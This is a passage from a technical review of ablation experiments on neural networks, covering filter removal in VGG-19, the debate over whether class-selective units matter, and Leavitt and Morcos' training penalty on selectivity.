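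This does little harm within the first layer of the digit classifier, where every unit has 784 incoming weights. Ranking those units by p-value gives the same order as ranking them by the distance of $\hat P$ from one half. The problem is greater when comparing layers, because a unit in the second hidden layer has only 20 incoming weights. If $\hat P$ is 0.6 for a unit in each layer, the formula gives a p-value of about 7 in a trillion for the first-layer unit and about 0.28 for the second-layer unit. Anyone ranking the two by p-value would conclude that the first had changed enormously and the second not at all. $\hat P$ would be a better measure, since it has the same meaning at any sample size.

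None of this refutes the finding. A crude measure of change usually weakens a correlation, so the true relation between weight change and importance could be stronger than the one Meyes and colleagues found. But their result supports a claim about shifts in the weight distribution more directly than it supports the broader claim that units matter in proportion to how much they learned.

The size of the final weights would be an easier measure because it requires no record of the initial weights. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2026 for individual weights. They ranked the weights of trained networks by size and by how much accuracy fell when each weight was set to zero, then compared the top 10% of each ranking. On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the weights in one top group were also in the other. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so size is informative but a poor substitute for ablation.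 The comparison is noisy in large networks because zeroing one weight out of millions hardly changes accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider it most reliable for LeNet-5, the smallest network they used.

Large weights clearly matter more as a group, even though size is a poor guide to which individual weights matter. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, against 6.3 points for a random 10%. Dividing the largest weights by a fixed factor lowered accuracy by 79.3 points, but this comparison is less fair because division changes large weights by more than small ones.

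### Groups of similar filters in VGG-19

In their second experiment, Meyes and colleagues used a pretrained VGG-19, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. To form each group of filters, they picked one filter as the reference and added the filters with the most similar weights until the group made up a set share of the layer. They then measured the network's accuracy without that group. They repeated this with every filter in the layer as the reference, and with shares from 1% to 25%.

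A layer of 512 filters gives 512 measurements at each group size, but the larger groups overlap heavily. At 25%, each group has 128 filters, and each filter belongs to 128 of the 512 groups on average. The measurements show how the damage depends on which kind of filter the network loses, but they aren't independent. They also all come from one set of trained weights, so they can't show how a VGG-19 trained from another seed would respond.

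If removing 128 similar filters hurts accuracy, the cause may be the loss of an entire kind of feature or just the loss of a quarter of the layer. Removing random groups of the same size distinguishes between these explanations. If removing similar groups does more damage than removing random ones, then filters with similar weights can compensate for each other when only some are removed.

Sensitivity differed between layers, and the layers numbered 33 and 46 in the paper stood out. Removing filters from a given layer lowered accuracy on some classes much more than on others, and certain layers seemed particularly important for certain classes. With the usual 50 test images per class, a difference of a few points between two classes means little. Zeroing weights may also have left constant outputs in this batch-normalized network, which would add to the differences between layers.

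### Which layers are 33 and 46?

VGG-19 has 19 layers with weights, 16 convolutional and three fully connected, so "layer 46" can't be an ordinary layer count. The numbers make sense as positions in the network's list of software modules. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* builds this list by adding three entries for every convolution (the convolution itself, a batch normalization and a ReLU) and one for every pooling step. Numbering the entries from 0 gives the following positions.

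| Stage | Filters per layer | Positions of the convolutions | Position of the pooling step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 128 | 7, 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 256 | 14, 17, 20, 23 | 26 |
| 4 | 512 | 27, 30, 33, 36 | 39 |
| 5 | 512 | 40, 43, 46, 49 | 52 |

Position 33 is the third convolution of the fourth stage, usually written conv4_3, and position 46 is the third convolution of the fifth stage, conv5_3. They are the 11th and 15th of the network's 16 convolutional layers.

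Numbering the list from 1 instead would make both entries ReLUs, which have no filters to remove. Without batch normalization, the list has only 37 entries, so there is no position 46. The other layer numbers in the paper, such as 7, 14, 17, 20, 40 and 49, all fall on convolutions too. The identification is therefore close to certain, and it also confirms that the network was the version with batch normalization. PyTorch currently lists an accuracy of 74.2% and a top-5 accuracy of 91.8% for that version.

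Both layers are in the deeper part of the network. Only five convolutions come after conv4_3, though position 33 of 53 sounds like the middle. The translation therefore matters when comparing the result with other work.

### Recovery training

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether a damaged network could recover. They removed filters and then trained the remaining ones further, which they called recovery training. After losing 25% of its filters, the network regained nearly all its accuracy within one epoch (one pass through the training images). When they removed about 80% in steps, it recovered to within 4 points of its original accuracy.

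Recovery after one epoch of retraining shows that the remaining filters could learn to do without the removed ones, which may still have been important before the ablation. An epoch on the full ImageNet training set is about 1.28 million images, which gives the remaining filters plenty of opportunity to learn new features or replace the lost ones. Recovery is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than an ablation that does no damage to begin with.

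Removal in steps also does less damage at a time than removing 80% at once. Each step leaves a network that still works reasonably well, which training can repair more easily than one that has collapsed.

Recovery depends on what is removed as well as how much. Chen and colleagues zeroed a tenth of all the weights in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, kept those weights at zero, and retrained the rest on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. When they removed the largest tenth, accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance. When they removed any other tenth, the networks recovered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure might partly reflect lost capacity. But every tenth contains the same number of weights, so the number removed can't explain why the networks failed to recover only when they lost the largest. A network still at chance after 20 epochs may have lost the ability to train at all, rather than knowledge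 it couldn't relearn.

### An earlier experiment with a robot controller

Meyes had already taken part in an ablation experiment on a network that controlled a robot instead of classifying images. For *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), Lillian, Meyes and Meisen trained a robot to guide a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The network processed the camera image with three convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers and three outputs for forward motion, sideways motion and rotation. They divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighboring neurons and silenced one group at a time. They trained the network from scratch five times, which gave 50 ablations.

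For each ablation, they recorded the sideways and rotational outputs on 24 images of wires, giving 48 numbers. They used a clustering algorithm to group the 50 ablations by the similarity of their effects. Six clusters fitted best. Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks, and three contained groups from all five. Lillian and colleagues concluded that each newly trained network develops regions with the same functions, comparable to the specialized areas of a brain.

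The evidence for this is thin. The six clusters had a quality score of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1, which indicates considerable overlap. With fifty ablations, each cluster holds about eight on average, and even eight drawn at random would usually include four or five of the networks. The "regions" are also arbitrary. The layer that Lillian and colleagues ablated was fully connected, so the order of its neurons has no meaning, and shuffling it would produce ten different groups in the same network. They argue that neighboring neurons should represent similar things because convolutions preserve the layout of the image, but that reasoning doesn't apply to this layer.

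Silencing a group of neurons shifted the robot's movement in one direction regardless of the image, for instance always to the right. This fits a problem with zero ablation, because the group may have been adding a fairly constant push to the left, which mean ablation would have kept.

### Three small convolutional networks in 2020

A year after the digit classifier, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) returned to small networks, this time with convolutional layers, in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*. They trained one network each on MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. The networks reached accuracies of 99.0% on MNIST, 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 95.3% on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

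These networks withstood the removal of units much better than the 2019 digit classifier. Removing smaller shares of a layer barely changed accuracy, so the researchers reported only removals of 50%. For each layer, they tested the removal of 100 random halves and averaged the drop in accuracy for each class. Removing one of 20 units could cut the 2019 network's accuracy by almost half, while removing a tenth or more of a layer had little effect on these networks. Width is the obvious explanation, though the networks also differ in depth, architecture and training.

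Ablation again harmed some classes more than others. In the digit network, accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes. Twos and sevens depended most on the third convolutional layer, while ones, eights and nines depended more evenly on all three. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network may use more of its capacity for sevens or represent threes more redundantly. The average drops in accuracy don't distinguish between these explanations.

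In the Japanese-character network, ablation in the first convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one character and by 0.4 points for another. In the hidden layers, the classes remained about as well separated as before the ablation, judging by how often an image's nearest neighbors belonged to the same class. The misclassified images mixed with other classes only in the output layer. This suggests that much of the information needed to tell the characters apart survived the ablation, but that the later weights, tuned to the intact network, processed it incorrectly. It would also help explain why recovery training can work so quickly. However, the researchers measured separation on two-dimensional maps of the activations, which distort distances.

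The main question in 2020 was whether any simple property identifies an important unit. Meyes and colleagues compared three: how strongly a unit responds to an image, how selectively it responds to one class, and how selectively its removal hurts one class. For the last they defined the ablation effect selectivity,

$$\mathrm{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}},$$

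where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy for any class and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change for the others. They placed all neurons on a two-dimensional map, with neurons that respond similarly close together, and colored the map by each property in turn. The colored regions did not match. Neurons that were most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active for it, and neither property picked out the neurons whose removal did the most damage. The researchers concluded that neither activity, nor selectivity, nor the effect of ablation is sufficient by itself to indicate a unit's importance for the task.

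The conclusion is probably right, but the maps support it less strongly than they seem to. Activity came from a single example image per class, while selectivity and ablation effects came from the whole test set, so part of the mismatch may just reflect the choice of image. The AES can also take extreme values when some classes improve. If one class changes by 10 points and the others by an average of −9, the formula gives 19, although its scale is supposed to resemble that of class selectivity, which has a maximum of 1. The researchers rescaled positive and negative values by their respective maximums, so a single unit whose changes nearly cancel in this way could make every other unit look unselective.

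Meyes and colleagues' maps show 17,280 neurons per network, which matches the total from counting every position in every feature map after pooling, plus the fully connected neurons. By that count, the first layer's 64 filters make up 12,544 neurons, or 73% of the total. In the clothing network, more than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, but a handful of first-layer filters could account for much of that difference.

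In each of the three networks, Meyes and colleagues tested whether classes with more errors were more sensitive to ablation, and whether classes that were easier to separate had more selective neurons or more neurons with class-specific ablation effects. They found no consistent pattern across the networks. Of the nine correlations, each calculated over only ten classes, one had a p-value below 0.05. In the clothing network, classes that were easier to separate had more neurons with class-specific ablation effects (a correlation of 0.68, with a p-value of 0.03). The same correlation was 0.50 for Japanese characters and −0.31 for digits. If no relationship existed, nine independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 37% of the time.

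Meyes and colleagues include the effect of ablation among the insufficient indicators, even though ablation is supposed to measure importance directly. They explain that removing one unit can't show whether the unit is important by itself or is part of an important path through the network that the removal interrupts.

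## Whether units that respond to one class matter more

Some units in a trained image classifier respond mostly to images of one class. They attract attention because it is easy to say what they seem to detect, and neuroscientists have long favored such cells in brains for the same reason. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether networks depend on these units more than on others, and concluded that they don't. Within months, Zhou and colleagues replied that the answer changes when damage is measured on individual classes.

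### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a unit's output over the test images of that class, after first averaging over all positions if the unit was a feature map. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

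Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. If a bed unit averages 9 on bedrooms and 0.5 on the other classes, its selectivity is (9 − 0.5)/(9 + 0.5), or 0.89. A unit that averages 5 on its best class and 4 on the others has a selectivity of (5 − 4)/(5 + 4), or 0.11.

The index does not measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit with averages of 0.09 and 0.005 also scores 0.89, although its output is a hundred times weaker than the bed unit's.

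The class selectivity index also becomes less informative as the number of classes grows. A unit that outputs 10 for two classes and 0 for the rest scores 0.80 when there are ten classes and 0.998 when there are 1,000. A unit that responds equally to 50 of 1,000 classes still scores 0.91. On ImageNet, a high score therefore doesn't mean the unit responds to a single class.

Another limitation, which Morcos and colleagues point out, is that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. They therefore repeated their experiments and got similar results using mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's output gives about the class, whichever classes it helps to tell apart.

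### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed single units from three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if removing a more selective unit always raises the loss more and −1 if it always raises the loss less. The correlation was 0.095 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

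If selectivity and damage jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.095 means that ablating the more selective unit does more damage in 53% of randomly chosen pairs, and a correlation of −0.428 means that it does so in 35%.

Part of the negative correlation could come from mixing layers. In the convolutional networks, selectivity rose with depth while ablation did more damage in early layers, so pooling all units can produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage are unrelated within each layer (an instance of Simpson's paradox). But Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer, and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relation and later layers showed none. Dead units can't explain the result, because they score 0 on selectivity and ablating them does no damage, which pushes the correlation up.

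Damage may still be predictable from a property other than selectivity. Pruning researchers had found that a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, predicts the effect of removing it. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between L1 norm and selectivity in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

They also found that batch normalization lowers selectivity while making networks more robust to ablation. They took these results as a sign that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to performance, and warned that methods which explain networks through such units may mislead. The correlations don't establish that selective units are harmful. A negative correlation means that removing selective units does less damage than removing others. If the selective units were harmful, removing them would improve the network.

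### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues agreed about overall accuracy. In their AlexNet trained on Places, removing any single unit in the layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Removing the bed unit, a typical case, lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

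For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. This somewhat overstates the damage, because it uses the largest of 365 noisy drops. The damaged classes made sense given what the unit responded to. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A few classes improved slightly after each removal, but Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit.

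Zhou and colleagues then removed several units from the fifth layer for each class, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing ten random units changed almost nothing. The layer has 256 units, so much of the ability to recognize a class depends on about 4% of them. The true drops may be a little smaller, because they seem to have chosen the units and measured the drops on the same images.

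#### Removing random directions instead of units

It might be that removing any part of a layer's activity hurts a few classes badly, whether or not that part is a unit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing random directions. At each position in the image, the layer's outputs form a vector $a$ with one number per unit. Removing a direction $q$ of length 1 changes the vector to

$$a' = a - (q\cdot a)\,q.$$

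Removing $q$ is ordinary zero ablation when $q$ points along a single unit, while a random $q$ involves a little of every unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated the whole layer at random, which gives as many perpendicular directions as there are units, and removed those directions one at a time.

The comparison is fair in that the random directions remove as much activity in total as the units do. This is because the squared amounts $(q\cdot a)^2$ add up to the squared length of $a$ for any complete set of perpendicular directions.

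In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a unit usually did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. This supports the view that networks store class information along individual units to some extent, which gives a reason to remove units rather than random directions.

#### Which properties predict the damage

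Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from removing a unit with four of its properties: its selectivity, its L1 norm, the correlation between its output and the network's predicted probability for a class, and its match with a visual concept. They measured the match by how much the regions where the unit was active overlapped with the regions that people had labeled as, say, "bed". The table shows how damage changes as each property increases.

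| Property of the unit | Overall accuracy drop | Maximum class accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger |
| Correlation with a class's probability | Smaller | Larger |
| Match with a visual concept | Smaller | Larger, but less clearly |
| L1 norm of the weights | Larger | Larger |

The reversed results in the first three rows are compatible. Suppose removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and doesn't affect the other 364, while removing a general unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Removing the general unit then lowers overall accuracy about nine times as much, but removing the selective unit lowers accuracy on the worst-hit class 40 times as much.

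Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note about these results, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, that the class most damaged by ablating a unit need not be the unit's preferred class. The network may have other features for recognizing the preferred class, while its recognition of a class that activates the unit less may depend entirely on that unit. When Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for every class, it performed far above chance but was right for only 38% of units.

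### Twenty units for ski resorts

In 2020, Bau, Zhou and colleagues repeated the class experiment with a larger network, a VGG-16 that sorted photographs into the same 365 kinds of scene. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units.

They needed a suitable score for one class. Plain accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else would be useless, because a network that never answers "ski resort" is right 99.7% of the time when all classes are equally common. They therefore used the balanced two-way score, which gives the two kinds of image equal weight:

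$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\,(h + r),$$

where $h$ is the share of ski resort images that the network accepts as ski resorts and $r$ is the share of other images that it rejects. A network that never answers "ski resort" has $h=0$ and $r=1$, which gives 50%. One that always answers "ski resort" also gets 50%.

| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
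|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The drop from 81.4% to 64.0% is larger than it looks on this scale. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, $r$ is close to 1, and the network recognizes about 63% of ski resorts with all units, 28% without the top four and 7% without the top twenty.

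Luck in the ranking can't explain the fall to 53.5%, because Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on held-out ones. Using separate images matters with so many units because, even if the measured drops were pure noise, the largest of 512 would be about three standard deviations above the average.

The same happened across all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

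Keeping 20 units preserves a good score on the two-way test, but a network can score well on that test despite many false alarms, because one class competes with 364 others. A score of 77.7% could mean that the network accepts 65.4% of ski resorts and 10% of all other scenes. With 100 images per class, it would then identify 65 ski resorts correctly and mislabel 3,640 other scenes as ski resorts, so fewer than 2% of its "ski resort" answers would be right. Removing the 20 units provides better evidence, because it shows that the intact network depends on them.

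The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, none of which is specific to ski resorts. Units that ranked among the top four for many classes also matched visual concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. The important units were therefore often selective for an object that several kinds of scene share. The selectivity index doesn't distinguish well between these units and units that respond to only one class. A snow unit that responds equally to ten of the 365 classes and to no others scores 0.95.

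### How well selectivity predicts the damage

The step-by-step removals by Zhou and colleagues and the ski resort experiment both chose units by the damage their removal did. They show that a class can depend on a small number of units, but not that selectivity is a good way to find those units. Barrett and colleagues addressed this question later in 2018, in a review with Morcos as a joint first author. Citing Zhou and colleagues, they put the correlation between selectivity and maximum class accuracy drop at about −0.22. The minus sign apparently comes from counting drops as negative numbers. Removing a highly selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, but Barrett and colleagues called the relation "significant but relatively weak" because some highly selective units were critical for a class and many were unimportant.

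This relation seems weak, although Zhou and colleagues had described it as particularly strong. A correlation of 0.22 means that the more selective of two random units does more damage to its worst-hit class in about 57% of pairs. Statistical significance is little evidence of a strong relation here, because with 256 units even a correlation of this size has a p-value of about 0.0004.

Much of the original dispute disappears once everyone measures the same outcome. For overall accuracy, both groups found that selectivity fails to identify the most important units. For accuracy on the worst-hit class, both accept that removing selective units does more damage on average. Zhou and colleagues kept selectivity as the predictor and changed the outcome to the drop in class accuracy. Chen and colleagues obscure this by describing the two as different proxies for importance. It remained unclear how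 useful selectivity is as a predictor and whether selective units are harmful.

#### Selective and strongly active units

One reason for the weak correlation may be that the index ignores how strongly a unit responds. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) measured selectivity and response strength separately in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. For a given class, they measured each unit's average output on that class and on other classes. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two averages and magnitude as their combined size. The index of Morcos and colleagues is essentially this selectivity divided by this magnitude, so it merges the two properties into one number.

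One study sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and activity, then removed one group at a time. It measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. Removing the most selective and most active group did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG-16, few other groups mattered much. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer made the correct class fall by nearly 300 places on average for images of bookcases. For images of juncos, a kind of bird, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

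An average over all selective units therefore mixes a few that matter greatly with many that hardly matter. But zero ablation complicates this conclusion because it disturbs the next layer more when a unit's average output is high. This could explain why highly active groups were important in MobileNetV2 regardless of selectivity. It explains the AlexNet and VGG-16 results less well, because ablating highly active but unselective groups did little damage in those networks. Mean ablation of the same groups would help show whether their high average output accounts for the damage.

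Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from the outputs of one group of units. Probes worked well on units that responded strongly to the class and on units that responded much more to other classes. Removing the second group had no effect on the network's ability to recognize the class. Those units carried information that wasn't necessary for recognizing the class, at least while the rest of the layer was intact.

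#### Predicting which class will suffer

Selectivity may be better at predicting which class a removal will hurt than which removal will do the most harm. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports silencing groups of face-selective units throughout a network. Recognition suffered more for images that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. Silencing only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer still gave a correlation of −0.54. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.22 above, because they concern groups of units and a different question.

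A recent experiment on sound supports the same conclusion. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examined a general-purpose audio model and found 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz, and 22 specific to angry and happy speech. Silencing the 22 speech neurons lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

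### Selectivity for edges

Morcos and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to units selective for simple features instead of classes. Jumpei Ukita tested one such feature, edge orientation, in *Causal importance of low-level feature selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2020, preprint 2018). He measured orientation selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers edges at one angle over others.

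According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units generalized better, and that removing highly orientation-selective units hurt accuracy more than removing units with low selectivity. Amjad and colleagues add that the difference appeared in shallow layers. Removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect, although orientation-selective filters occurred at various depths.

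This is compatible with the negative relation that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers, because a unit can be very selective for edges and almost unselective for classes. Suppose a unit responds with 8 to vertical edges and 1 to edges at other angles. The same formula gives it an orientation selectivity of 0.78. But vertical edges appear in doorways, fences and tree trunks, so its average output might be 3.0 for its best class and 2.6 for the others. Its class selectivity would then be only 0.07. Removing the unit could slightly reduce accuracy on many classes, the pattern that lowers overall accuracy most.

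The early units with high class selectivity may be the less useful ones. They might respond, for example, to a background color that happens to be common in one class. Neither experiment tests this explanation. Testing it would require measuring both kinds of selectivity in the same units.

### Whether selective units are harmful

Neuroscientists at Osaka University ran the clearest test of the suggestion that selective units are harmful. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed each of the 4,096 neurons in each of the first two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7) of AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. In all four layers, removing a more selective neuron tended to do less damage. The table compares these results with those of Morcos and colleagues, with each correlation again converted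 into pairs of units.

| Units | Study | Correlation of selectivity with rise in overall loss | Pairs in which the more selective unit does more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Morcos and colleagues | 0.095 | 53% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Morcos and colleagues | −0.428 | 35% |
| AlexNet, fc6 | Kanda and colleagues | −0.43 | 35% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | Kanda and colleagues | −0.09 | 47% |
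| VGG-19, fc6 | Kanda and colleagues | −0.32 | 39% |
| VGG-19, fc7 | Kanda and colleagues | −0.10 | 47% |

Removing some selective neurons did improve the network. In AlexNet's fc6, 597 of the 2,048 neurons with above-median selectivity (29%) lowered the loss when removed. The share in VGG-19 was 30%. Most selective neurons therefore still helped overall, and the improvements from removing the others were small. Removing one neuron with a selectivity of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%, while removing another with a selectivity of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. Kanda and colleagues call the second neuron non-selective, but its score means that it responded almost six times as strongly to its preferred category as to the average of the others.

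For the 597 neurons, they compared the loss on each neuron's preferred category with the loss on all the others. Removing a neuron typically made the preferred category worse and the others better. The improvement on the others follows almost automatically from how the neurons were selected, since overall loss can hardly fall unless most of the 999 other categories improve. The damage to the preferred category is more informative because it shows that these neurons helped with that category even though they were harmful on balance. For example, a neuron that raises the score for "junco" lowers the loss on juncos but raises it when the neuron responds to some other bird.

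The choice of images limits these results. Kanda and colleagues used only the five images per category that the networks classified best. On such easy images, a neuron that matters in borderline cases may seem useless. Averages over five images are also noisy, and taking the highest of 1,000 noisy averages makes every neuron look more selective than it is.

In tests on groups of neurons, a fully connected layer reduced to 1,000 neurons had the highest top-5 accuracy when it kept a mixture of selective and less selective neurons, and did worse with only one kind. If selective neurons were harmful in general, a layer without any should have done best. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) likewise found that removing the most selective channels first from a trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing channels at random, so these channels are less important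 for overall accuracy but not harmful.

The results from the two 2018–2020 lines of work still conflict for later layers. Morcos and colleagues found no relation there between selectivity and damage, while Kanda and colleagues found a clear negative relation in fc6, which comes after all the convolutional layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training explain the conflict. However, the last convolutional layer in both AlexNet and VGG-19 was an exception to the negative relation, which fits the result from Morcos and colleagues better.

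As Leavitt and Morcos argue, ablating a trained network can't settle whether it would have done better if it had never formed selective units.

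## Changing class selectivity during training instead of removing units

Ablation removes units after the network's weights have adjusted to one another during training, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Redundancy can also hide how much the network depends on a selective signal. To avoid both problems, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training instead of removing units. They lowered the selectivity of all units together and compared the accuracy of the finished networks.

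### A selectivity term in the loss

The class selectivity index changes smoothly with a network's weights, so training can lower or raise it in the same way as it lowers the classification loss. Leavitt and Morcos minimized

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $SI_u$ is the selectivity of unit $u$, $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of convolutional layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating the selectivity term. The term excludes the output layer, whose units must be selective because each one represents a class.

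A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ encourages it, and zero gives ordinary training. Suppose the classification loss is 2.00 and the average selectivity is 0.35. With $\alpha = -1$, the total loss is 2.35. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 reduces the penalty by 0.13, so the total falls as long as the classification loss rises by less than 0.13. With $\alpha = +1$, the total is 1.65, and making the units more selective lowers it further.

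Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained a ResNet20 and a VGG16 variant on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each value of $\alpha$, which was enough to detect differences well under one percentage point.

### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

| Network | Selectivity after ordinary training | Selectivity with the penalty | Change in test accuracy (points) |
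|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

A unit with selectivity $s$ responds $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times as strongly to its preferred class as to the average of the others. This ratio is about 2.1 at a selectivity of 0.35, 1.3 at 0.12, and 1.02 at 0.01. The ResNet20 in the fourth row lost only about 2 points even though the average response of its typical unit barely differed between classes. Its units may still have carried information about the class, because the index averages over all positions in a feature map. For example, a unit that responds at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for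 another can have a selectivity of zero.

In the ResNet18, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at $\alpha = -1$, and every value from −0.1 to −2.5 beat ordinary training. Neither CIFAR-10 network improved. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the selectivity a network learns by itself can limit its performance. The ResNet18's gain might also come from reduced overfitting, since Tiny ImageNet has few training images per class and many constraints on training reduce overfitting on such data. The same term with the opposite sign lowered accuracy, so not every constraint helps, but a penalty unrelated to classes would be a better control.

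Encouraging selectivity consistently lowered accuracy. Even the smallest positive value, $\alpha = 0.1$, lowered it significantly in ResNet18 and VGG16, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. In ResNet20, large positive values also produced many dead units, which could have explained the loss. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed. Units can also raise their selectivity index by staying silent for nearly all images, but at $\alpha = 0.7$ accuracy in ResNet20 had already fallen by 5 points while most units still responded to over 80% of images.

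*Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Facebook AI's own summary of the work, concludes that ordinary training produces as much selectivity as a network can have without harm. That fits the CIFAR-10 networks but not the ResNet18, which performed better with less selectivity.

The results also depended on the layer. Penalizing selectivity only in the first three layers improved the ResNet18 and had little or no effect on the ResNet20. In the last three layers, the same penalty improved the ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made the ResNet20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

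### Whether selectivity moved into combinations of units

A layer can stay selective even when its units become less selective. Suppose one unit averages 6 on bedrooms and 5 on every other class, while a second averages 5 on all classes. Their selectivity indices are 0.09 and 0. But the next layer can subtract the second unit from the first with two weights, which gives an average of 1 for bedrooms and 0 for every other class. Training could therefore lower the selectivity penalty without losing any selective signal.

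Leavitt and Morcos made two checks. One used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in two layers that correlate most strongly and converts the correlations into a distance. The distance stays at zero if a layer's units are mixed in any reversible linear way, such as a rotation. They measured the distances between networks trained with the same penalty from different seeds (190 pairs), and between these networks and ordinary ones (400 pairs). If the penalty only moved selectivity into combinations of units, the two sets of distances should be similar. The distances to ordinary networks were larger for every penalty except the weakest one in ResNet18, and they grew with the penalty's strength.

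This shows that the penalty did more than mix the units, but not that the change was in selectivity. The comparison would be stronger if it included the distances among ordinary networks, which might differ more from one another than the penalized ones do.

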